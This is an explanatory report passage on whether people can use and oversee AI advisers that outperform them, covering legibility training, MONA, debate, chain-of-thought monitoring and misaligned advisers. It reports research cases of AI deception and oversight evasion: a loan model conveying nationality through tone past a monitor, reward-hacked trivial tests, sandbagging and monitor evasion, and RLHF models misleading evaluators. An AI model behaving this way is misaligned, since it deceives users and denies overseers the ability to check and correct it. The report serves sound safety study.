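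The figures also show why people with an AI's help often do worse than the AI alone. Someone who accepted every recommendation would be right 80 times, more often than the person in either of the first two rows. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an In-Mind article for general readers, describes this pattern in medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching and fake-review detection. In one study of lung cancer scans, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and the AI about 80%. Radiologists who worked with the AI still made worse diagnoses than the AI alone. The article cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone for the general finding that AI help improves people's results but often leaves them below the AI's own level.

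The article attributes the losses mainly to people's attitudes. They want to contribute to decisions they are responsible for, they underestimate the system's accuracy, and they trust human judgement more than a machine's. A technical account of how the AI reached its answer, such as a highlighted region of an image, addresses none of these attitudes. The article describes such accounts as often unhelpful and sometimes confusing.

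If the AI were right in 98 cases out of 100, an explanation that merely persuaded people would usually improve their decisions, because it would nearly always persuade them of something true. But it would not make them better at catching the two mistakes. The explanation would in effect encourage people to delegate decisions to the AI, and telling them how accurate it is might do this more honestly.

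Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they let a person verify the recommendation. In their maze example, showing a single path was enough to do this. But to verify that a chess move wins, the player needs an answer to every reply, so a single line of play proves very little.

Some chess explanations do pass this test. If the player's intended move allows checkmate on the next turn, the adviser can show the checkmate and the player can verify it. An adviser may therefore be able to prove that a person's plan is bad even when it can't briefly prove that its alternative is good. The player still has to take the alternative on trust, but has a sound reason to give up the original plan. Designers can also train models to produce answers that are easier to check, though this makes the answers somewhat less accurate.

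When a person can't check an answer, information about the adviser may help. In-Mind suggests that a system could label its confidence as low, medium or high, because people find exact percentages hard to use. The system could also tell people which kinds of case it handles badly. If this information is accurate, it helps people to be sceptical when they should be, but they learn nothing from it about the decision itself.

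### Skill when the advice stops

An adviser that improves a person's decisions today may make them better or worse at deciding alone. Go professionals mostly use programs for study and play without them, so their match results reflect their own skill. Someone who has an adviser during the task may do equally well just by obeying it. Shin and colleagues (2020) showed that their measure of decision quality could detect a professional who had cheated by using a program during a match. A small gap between a person's moves and the AI's is therefore evidence of learning only if the person had no help at the time.

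Sinchaisri's electric-car experiments met that condition, because they tested people after the advice had stopped. Precise instructions prepared people for similar journeys less well than broad advice, unless the instructions came with a reason. This suggests the reason helped people continue alone. An explanation may therefore be worth giving for its effect on later decisions, even if it doesn't improve the current one.

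Evidence from Go suggests that what people learn may also make their later decisions harder. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call tension, which is how strongly the fates of different groups of stones and disputed areas depend on each other. When tension is high, a single move can affect several fights at once. Tension has been consistently higher in professional games since 2016 than in those from 2000 to 2015, and close to the level in games played by the Go program Leela Zero.

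AlphaGo can't be the whole cause, because tension began to rise around 2008. The researchers note that this was soon after Crazy Stone and other Go programs first used a new search method, but those programs were far from superhuman. Tension did rise fastest between 2016 and 2019.

Cerioli and colleagues cautiously conclude that people have learned to play in more complex positions but still have more difficulty with them than programs do. When the outcome of a game is still open, people make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while strong programs seem to keep their error rate low.

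A professional who learns from a program to leave several fights unresolved then has to resolve them without it, much like the chess player with one lifeline. The choice may still work in practice, because the opponent is also human and faces the same complications. But the improvement that Shin and colleagues found in 2023 covers only the first 60 moves, and a professional game in the Korean data lasts 216 on average, so the finding doesn't show that players now handle the rest of the game better. A tutor that improves a player's opening faster than their middlegame would still need to recommend some simpler positions until the middlegame catches up.

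## What does it cost to make an AI's answers checkable?

In the best-known experiment, a language model trained to write checkable solutions to school maths problems got about 60% of them right, while a model trained only to be correct got about 80%. A later method avoided nearly all of this loss by having a second model rewrite the first one's solutions, but nobody has tested whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check. Another approach, training an AI to take only steps that an overseer can recognise as good in advance, rules out good strategies that would have surprised the overseer. Formal proof requires the claim to be stated exactly, which is possible for few practical decisions.

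### A game between a prover and a verifier

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts a game that Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A strong model, the prover, writes step-by-step solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The researchers knew the right answer to every problem.

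They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Each round of the game has four steps:

1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some of them wrong.
2. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
3. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
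4. They add the new solutions, including the convincing wrong ones, to the verifier's training examples, and begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The sneaky role trains the verifier on mistakes designed to fool it. At first the prover easily finds wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The next verifier is trained on those solutions, so the prover has to find other ways to fool it, which takes longer and longer over several rounds.

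An ideal game would end with completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover always writes a correct solution and the verifier always accepts it. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution a model of the prover's type could write. Real models achieve neither, so the researchers measured how much training a new sneaky prover needed before it could fool the verifier.

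The model that checks the solutions (the verifier) has to be weaker than the model that writes them (the prover), but not too much weaker. With a verifier ten times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and the prover wrote poor solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small model cannot check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model its own size, but they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

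The reward that worked best also suggests a reason for part of the trade-off. It gave a fixed penalty to any solution with a below-average verifier score, even a correct one, which discouraged sound arguments that the verifier scored poorly. An alternative reward put correctness first, but the helpful and sneaky solutions soon developed different styles, so a verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

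### The legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

The researchers then had 75 people make 15,983 judgements of whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the correctness-only model's solutions as on those from the model before this training. They judged the checkable model's solutions about as well as those from the model before training.

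The model trained to give checkable answers gained only half as much accuracy as the one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their final accuracies at 60% and 80%, which would mean both started at about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax. They credit the idea to Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which uses "performance tax" for any performance a system loses by being aligned.

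Better human judgement does not automatically make up for the lost accuracy. Suppose that people misjudge 15% of the checkable model's solutions and 30% of the correctness-only model's, and that they are equally likely to misjudge right and wrong ones. Out of 100 problems, the results would be:

| Model | Right solutions written | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
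| Correctness-only | 80 | 56 | 6 |
| Checkable | 60 | 51 | 6 |

People accept six wrong solutions from each model, because the model that is harder to check gives half as many wrong solutions but people misjudge its solutions twice as often. They also get five more right solutions from it. If people always misjudge its solutions twice as often, the checkable model gives them more right solutions only when they misjudge more than 20% of the checkable model's solutions.

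Assuming that errors are evenly spread favours the correctness-only model. In the experiment, people had the most trouble with its solutions to problems it could not reliably solve, and those solutions are the most likely to be wrong. If people accepted half of its wrong solutions, they would accept ten instead of six.

The calculation also assumes that we know each model's accuracy. If an adviser works on questions that nobody else can answer, people may have no way of knowing whether it is right 80% of the time or 30%. Checking is then much more useful, because it is the only way to find out. But this training method needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained on such problems would also write checkable solutions to problems without known answers, but they did not test this, and they used only one set of fairly easy problems.

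### A separate model to explain the answer

Kirchner and colleagues pointed out that they had required the prover to solve the problem and convince the verifier in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn the first model's working into a readable argument.

To test this idea, Kim and Lee trained a solver for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's work and played the game against a verifier. In the faithful role, the translator had to write a solution that ended with the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it had to argue convincingly for a wrong answer.

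| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so making the answers checkable barely reduced accuracy. But the gap of nearly 35 points between the old and new methods probably exaggerates the new method's benefit. Kim and Lee used much smaller models than Kirchner and colleagues, changed several details of the older method and stopped it after four rounds. Their version also had to write its checkable solution immediately, without first working through the problem. They acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low score.

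Kim and Lee acknowledge that they did not test the solutions on people. They report that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and better structured, but one of their samples shows that a shorter solution can be harder to check. In the problem, people borrowed 42 library books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver calculates 126 books for today, adds yesterday's 42 and answers 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator lists 42 books for yesterday and 126 for today, then answers 168 without adding them. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126.

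A reader who checks each written step will find no error in either solution, but one who expects the last calculation to give the answer will prefer the wrong solution. The translator had included the addition before its training.

### Whether the written reason is the real one

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. A matching answer does not show that the solver followed the steps in the translation. The solver might have made two mistakes that cancelled out, and the translator might then have supplied a correct argument.

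In mathematics, a system's real reason for its answer often doesn't matter, because a valid argument proves its conclusion however anyone found it. The real reason matters more when the argument cannot settle the question. Suppose a system recommends an operation and cites its low complication rate. The patient can check the rate, but if the system actually chose the operation because it earns the hospital more money, the patient would want to know, since a cheaper treatment might have been just as safe.

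One way to look for a hidden reason is to change the suspected factor, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did this in *MONA* (2025) with a model that reviewed invented loan applications. The model summarised the important factors, then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any discussion of nationality in the summary.

The researchers rigged the correct decisions so that they always favoured Welsh applicants over English ones. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

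After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored above 0.4, even though its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, one applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The model summarised her finances favourably when the application said she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when the researchers changed only her nationality to English. Across the applications, switching nationality greatly reduced the model's score, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality.

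The model probably didn't learn to be indirect from the monitor. The researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

A reader could have confirmed every figure in the summary without learning why the model made its decision. The researchers found the reason because they knew which factor to change. Such a test can show that a written explanation, including a translator's, leaves something out, but not that it is complete, because the decision may depend on a factor nobody thought to test.

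### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

Farquhar and colleagues used the loan test to study a training method that removes the reason to hide information. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, later rewards don't count:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

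The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. It must not depend on what happens afterwards.

In the loan test, ordinary training reinforced the biased summaries because they led to decisions that earned high rewards. MONA evaluated each summary on its own, so conveying nationality earned no extra reward. The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4, roughly the most it could earn without using nationality, and switching nationality made no difference.

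In a second experiment, a model had to write ten tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the faulty reward used in training, but its programs did better on the researchers' own tests.

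What we lose by using MONA depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the strictest version, overseers predict how well they could finish the task themselves after the AI's step. If their predictions were accurate, the AI would choose the action with the highest Q(s, a, πH), which is also the best choice for an adviser that can speak only once. In Hart's chess position, it would choose the plain move. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI trained on accurate predictions does at least as well as the overseer would alone.

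They expect a looser version to be more useful, in which the overseer predicts how much a step will help if the AI carries on with the task. The AI can then pursue plans that the overseer can recognise as good but could not carry out. That is fine if the AI finishes the job, but not if it hands the job back to the overseer.

Neither version would reward a step whose merit the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Giving up such moves makes little sense in Go, where the rules determine exactly who has won. But when the measure of success is flawed, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or exploiting the flaw. If the overseer cannot tell which, MONA gives up the brilliant strategy along with the harmful one.

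Nobody knows how many good strategies MONA would lose in practice. The paper's three tests show that it can prevent bad strategies, but they could not measure this loss because the surprising strategy was the undesirable one in all of them. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the result of the simplest test, in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid, and began to compare different ways of learning the approval.

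The approval also has to remain a forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based it on decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the summaries began to convey nationality again. And MONA doesn't stop the model from misleading the overseer within a single step. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose misbehaviour they think people can still detect and correct.

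### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Each has a reason to point out the other's weakest step, so the judge can focus on the disputed points.

This could save a lot of work on the invented five-move chess plan from the previous section, which took 363 answers to explain in full. In a debate about whether the plan wins, the critic chooses one of the opponent's replies and the plan's defender answers it. They do this five times, and the judge reads the five answers and assesses the final position.

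In a debate, the judge can learn more than usual from a single line of play, because the critic chooses the replies. A strong enough critic will steer the debate towards any flaw in the plan, and the defender of a sound plan will have an answer to every reply. The method fails if the critic misses a flaw or the judge can't assess the final position.

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues in which debates between people did not help human judges with limited time. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that people judged better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between models trained to be persuasive helped both people and weaker models reach the right answer.

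These experiments mainly used questions about stories. The debaters' advantage was information that the judge lacked, and they could support their claims with verified quotations from the text. A superhuman adviser's advantage is skill, as in chess, where no quotation can show that a move wins. The results are therefore weaker evidence about advice that is hard to understand even when all the facts are available.

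A debate held after a model has answered doesn't make the answer less accurate, so it avoids the legibility tax. But it requires a second capable model and more of the judge's time. If the judge decides which answer to use, wrong verdicts also lower accuracy.

### How readable models' reasoning is now

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring works less well for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. The news site Forkast reports that the score for such control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. A higher score is worse for oversight because the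 model can shape what the monitors read.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection during sabotage tasks. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it says Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

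Astra also uses a design called a looped transformer, which repeats some of its internal computation without writing it out. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the design further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

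Developers, however, have published aims to keep their models' work open to human oversight. OpenAI says that keeping the chain of thought monitorable is a core goal of its research. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that a model that works very fast and with superhuman skill may need to take active steps to let people oversee its work.

Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the chain of thought itself to be readable might make a model less accurate and better at hiding its intentions. This is an argument for a separate translator, which leaves the original reasoning alone. People would still need access to that reasoning, because a translation that matches the answer may leave out how the model reached it.

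### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked much more strictly. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the library translator had left the addition out of a formal proof, the program would have rejected the proof.

A program can check a proof even if nobody understands why the proof works. The proof can be thousands of steps long and contain no idea that a mathematician finds familiar, and still be certain unless the checking program has an error.

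People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A model that writes both the statement and the proof could prove an easier statement than the one they intended, much as the model in the programming test wrote tests that were too easy. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than reading the proof, but the reader has to know the subject.

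In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, so readers can rely on those theorems as formally stated even if they cannot follow the arguments. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so they remain unconfirmed until someone formalises them or experts check them.

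This kind of certainty is possible only for claims that someone can state exactly. "This move forces a win" qualifies because the rules of chess define every term in it. "This is the best treatment for this patient" can't be stated that exactly, because it depends on uncertain facts about the patient's body and on what the patient wants. Even a proven claim may not be useful advice. Hart's player could still have lost with a machine-checked proof that the brilliant move wins, if there was no way to look up the right reply at every later move.

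## What can go wrong when an adviser adapts to a person's limits?

To adapt its advice, an adviser must predict the mistakes a person will make, and an adviser with bad aims could use the same predictions to exploit that person. Hamade and colleagues' chess programs used one model of Maia, a program that imitates human players, both to help their partner and to trick the opposing Maia. Even an adviser with good aims may have to misstate its beliefs to get the person to make the right decision. An adviser with bad aims can give a false report that fits everything the person knows, and one trained to win approval can learn to win it with wrong answers. Unadapted advice carries some of these risks too, because the person cannot test it.

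### Overstated confidence

People often ignore advice that comes with a modest confidence figure, even when the adviser is more reliable than they are. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested whether exaggerating the figure would improve their decisions. Each participant answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four tasks: dating a painting, naming the city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm or guessing someone's income level from census data. Participants marked their answer on a sliding scale that also showed how sure they were. They then saw the advice on the same scale and could move their marker.

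The "AI" advice was actually an average of answers from earlier participants who had worked without help. It was right about 80% of the time, and its confidence was roughly calibrated, so answers given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

In a first round, people changed their response after about half of the advice. The researchers used these responses to train a model of when people take notice of advice and how much they then change their response. They then used the model to look for the adjustment to the advice's confidence figures that would make people's final answers most accurate. The adjustment changed only the confidence shown, never which answer the advice favoured. For example, a figure of 70% might become 80%, according to *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an account by Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

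In the main test, 50 American participants for each task saw either the calibrated or the exaggerated figures. According to Stanford HAI, exaggeration improved accuracy by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task. British participants did only two of the tasks, and their gain was 8.5% for paintings and 1.7% for cities.

To see where such a gain can come from, suppose an AI is 70% sure of each of its answers to 100 questions and gets 70 right, while people alone would get 60 right. People ignore advice given with less than 75% confidence, so they get 60 right if they see the true figure, but follow the advice and get 70 right if they see 80%. But an expert who would have got 80 right alone would get only 70 right if the exaggerated figure persuaded them to follow the advice. The study included no expert tasks, and its advice was generally better than the participants' own judgement. Gains were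 larger on the two tasks where the advice was more accurate.

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead the user, and they say the method is not yet suitable for practical use. Zou argues that some errors are inevitable because a fallible person makes the final decision, and that calibrated advice doesn't prevent errors either if people ignore it. This is a fair defence of the average result. But the person making the final decision needs an accurate figure to know when to overrule the adviser, and the AI gives them an exaggerated one.

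The exaggeration would also stop working once people learned of it, because they would read the 80% as 70%. An honest adviser could instead say that it is right 70% of the time on questions like this one, and that most people are right 60% of the time. The study didn't test whether such a statement would work as well as the exaggeration.

### Correcting for what the person already believes

The same temptation arises when the advice is a number. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who averages the adviser's number with their own estimate, giving more weight to whichever they think is more precise. An adviser that knows these weights can choose its number so that the average equals its target.

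Suppose a customer expects a building job to take 10 days, the adviser believes it will take 20, and the customer gives both figures equal weight. If the adviser says 20, the customer plans for 15. If it says 30, the customer plans for 20, the figure the adviser believes. If the customer also asks a chatbot that predictably answers 17, and gives all three figures equal weight, the adviser has to say 33 for the customer to plan for 20.

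When the adviser doesn't know whether the customer will ask the chatbot, no single number is right in both cases. In the model, the adviser's expected loss is therefore zero when people always or never consult a second source, and greatest when they sometimes do.

The customer reaches the right figure only if they take the adviser's figure at face value. An adviser can use the same calculation to lead the customer to a false figure, and Liu and Sinchaisri allow the target figure to reflect an institution's objectives instead of the truth. A building firm that wanted the customer to plan for 25 days could have its adviser say 40.

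### Whether to mention the better option

An adviser can recommend the plain chess move over the brilliant one without saying anything false. In the invented position from the start of this report, the player scores 0.6 on average after the plain move and 0.3 after the brilliant one. So "This move should give you the best result" is true, and it stays true when the player learns about the stronger move. An exaggerated confidence figure is different, because people stop believing it once they learn it was exaggerated. The recommendation misleads only if the player takes it for the strongest move on the board.

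The main reason to disclose the stronger move is that the adviser's forecast may be wrong for this player. Suppose that 100 players with the same rating reach the position. Twenty of them have studied similar positions and would score 0.9 after the brilliant move, while the other 80 would score 0.15. The average is 0.3, as the adviser predicts. If the adviser mentions only the plain move, everyone scores 0.6. If it mentions both and only the 20 prepared players choose the brilliant move, the average rises to 0.66.

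Mentioning the brilliant move will also tempt some of the unprepared players to try it. Each prepared player who switches gains 0.3, and each unprepared player who switches loses 0.45. If all 20 prepared players switch, mentioning the move improves the average as long as no more than 13 of the other 80 switch too. The adviser can reduce the temptation by saying what the move requires, for example five hard moves in a row.

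Disclosing the better option also makes the adviser easier to supervise. Unless people can see what a system left out, they can't tell whether it recommends weaker options for the user's sake or for its owner's profit. A person who knows about the better option can also look for help with the later steps, which may make it the right choice.

The adviser can disclose different things at different times. A chess adviser could say before the game that it chooses moves to suit the player's rating, then show the stronger moves afterwards, when the player is no longer tempted to play them. But an adviser helping a patient choose an operation should mention the alternative before the choice, because the patient gains little from hearing about it afterwards.

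### A false report that fits the facts

Disclosure helps only if the adviser is truthful. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), Fudenberg and Liang, economists at MIT and Northwestern University, study how far to rely on an AI that may be misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with its users' aims.

In the main example, a designer must decide which patients get a risky treatment. The designer knows from past data that it helps 40% of patients and fails for the other 60%, but doesn't know which patients it will help. Each correct treatment scores 1, each mistaken treatment loses 1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. Without more information, treating everyone in a group of 100 would score 40 − 60 = −20, so the designer treats nobody and scores 0.

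The designer then gives the AI another fact about the patients, which divides them into groups of 40 and 60. The designer doesn't know how this fact relates to the treatment, so the AI reports how many patients in each group need it. The designer treats a group if the report implies that at least half of its members need the treatment.

Suppose that in truth everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A misaligned AI can reverse the pattern:

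| | Need treatment in the group of 40 | Need treatment in the group of 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| False report | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The false report gives the correct total and the correct group sizes, which are all the designer can check. It implies that two thirds of the larger group need treatment. The designer therefore treats all 60 people in that group, none of whom need it, and leaves out all 40 who do. The score is −60, compared with 40 after an honest report.

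### What limiting the AI's information gains and loses

The designer can't detect the lie, but can limit how many patients it affects. Suppose the designer instead gives the AI a fact that singles out only 19 of the 100 patients. A misaligned AI can still get those 19 treated even if none of them need it. It can't get the other 81 treated, because it would have to claim that at least 41 of them need treatment, and the designer knows that only 40 patients do.

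| Information given to the AI | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A fact that singles out 19 patients | 19 | −19 |
| A fact that divides patients into 40 and 60 | 40 | −60 |

Limiting the information reduces the greatest possible loss from 60 to 19. But even a perfectly honest AI can then direct the treatment to only 19 of the 40 patients who need it.

The right choice depends on how likely the AI is to be misaligned. If we weight the best and worst cases by that probability, the designer should give the AI the fuller information below about one third, the limited information between one third and one half, and nothing above one half.

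The trade-off is simpler when fewer than a third of patients need treatment, because a misaligned AI can no longer make a believable case for treating the majority. Each patient the AI can single out therefore adds as much to the possible gain as to the possible loss. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI can single out only 1%, it can cause at most that 1% to receive treatment they don't need.

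These results assume that the aligned AI is perfectly honest, that the misaligned one does as much harm as it can, and that there is only one decision. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated advice to future research. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that handing a moderately misaligned AI one type of problem can be rational if its better knowledge or wider reach brings enough benefit. It also finds that handing over every decision is rational only if the AI is nearly perfectly aligned.

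Designers can also choose whether to give an AI a record of someone's past mistakes. An adviser that knew only a chess player's rating could set fewer personal traps than one that had studied thousands of the player's games. But it would also help less, as Hamade and colleagues' games showed.

### Training on approval

An adviser can become misleading without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce ones that would earn high ratings. The ratings reward answers that look right to the raters, even when they are wrong.

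Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the difference on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to judge it. In the other, a model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to judge it. For question answering, the researchers used two versions of a reward based on human ratings. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way.

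Training made people approve the answers more often but barely made the answers more correct. The last two columns show how often people accepted wrong answers to problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
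| Questions, rewarded by general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so the evaluators relied on tests they wrote themselves, which the programs often passed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so they were not being lazy.

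The reward caused the problem. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' answers improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The study used small models that are now far out of date and gave evaluators little time, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But it does show that ordinary training can produce this behaviour without any instruction to deceive.

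Adapting advice to improve a person's results is different from adapting it to make it easier to accept. The fitted chess move is the one that should give the player the best result, whether or not the player likes it. A designer who chose the advice people accept most readily would be rewarding approval, and in the kitchen game would have picked the worse tip.

### Persuasion without accuracy

Later experiments tested how well AI persuades when asked to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) compared AI systems with people in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

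The AI systems moved opinion further than every group of people did, leading ordinary participants by 8.2 points on a 100-point scale, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, who included four world champions, by 4.6. After about eight hours of coaching, in which they could chat with the AI, review their earlier conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place, debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

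That lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 50 words after a delay of about 90 seconds. The limit cut the factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate, so they seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

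Another experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But a misleading adviser can still do harm if the person acts before the effect fades.

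These experiments show that feeling convinced by an AI is weak evidence that it is right. They don't show that AI advisers mislead people by default, because the researchers had told these systems to persuade, and policy positions can't be checked against a known correct answer. The experiments also suggest a benefit of short advice, since a single tip can't persuade people with dozens of claims, although the same limit makes good advice less persuasive too.

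### Honest and lying advisers in chess

A few members of LessWrong tried to find out whether a weak chess player can benefit from stronger advisers when most of them are lying. The player faced a chess program and had three advisers, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose. *Deception chess*, a call for players, compares the setup to doing AI research with help from an AI that may be malicious.

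*Deception Chess*, the organiser Zane's account of the first game, reports that the player won but put a 70% probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser. That liar had spent most of the game giving good advice to build trust, and the computer opponent collapsed before he could exploit that trust. He did once invent a danger to the queen to talk the player out of what he thought was the best move. An engine later showed that the danger was real, so his lie had saved the player from a serious mistake.

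The player had concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers, and found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones. This worked with advisers who were only moderately stronger. In the second game, the player was new to chess and short of time. He followed a liar's advice to capture a rook, although the honest adviser insisted that it was a terrible mistake. He lost his queen and the game.

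Two games show how honest advice can fail when other advisers are lying, though games with improvised rules can't settle much. In the first game, Zane was the honest adviser and recommended giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, but everyone found the sacrifice suspicious and the player chose another move. Zane wondered afterwards whether he should have kept quiet about good moves that looked suspicious, but he also thought it was very risky to help someone by being less than honest with them.

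### The risk in advice that makes no allowance for the person

Requiring an adviser to state the best action, without adapting to people's weaknesses, would rule out exaggerated confidence and corrected numbers, and the adviser would need no model of the person's mistakes. But the adviser could still lie. A misaligned chess adviser could recommend a losing move and call it brilliant, and a player who had learned to accept baffling moves would have no reason to object.

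The false medical report worked without any model of the designer's weaknesses, because the AI only had to know what the designer could check. Similarly, people found it harder to locate the errors in Wen and colleagues' programs when they could not read the code, and a more complicated solution has more places where an error could go unnoticed. Prover-verifier training therefore adapts answers to a weaker judge so that wrong ones are easier to reject.

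The risk therefore depends on which limit the adviser adapts to. A person has some chance of noticing when advice goes wrong if it stays within what they can carry out or check, but not if it is shaped by what they will accept. A designer can test which limit the adviser is adapting to by scoring it on results and having a second system look for better options that it didn't mention. In chess, an engine can look for such options after every game. In fields with no such engine, a person may have to judge the adviser by past results that came partly from their own mistakes.

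## Can people keep control of decisions they cannot evaluate?

People can keep some control of decisions they cannot evaluate, but less than they formally have. Someone who cannot judge an AI's plan can still set the goals and stop the plan if bad results appear in time. The right to approve the plan adds little, because a person who can't judge it will usually approve whatever the AI proposes. If nobody can undo the decision, people need another way to check the plan or a good reason to trust the AI. An AI's success on tasks people can check is weaker evidence of its trustworthiness than it seems.

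### What control can mean

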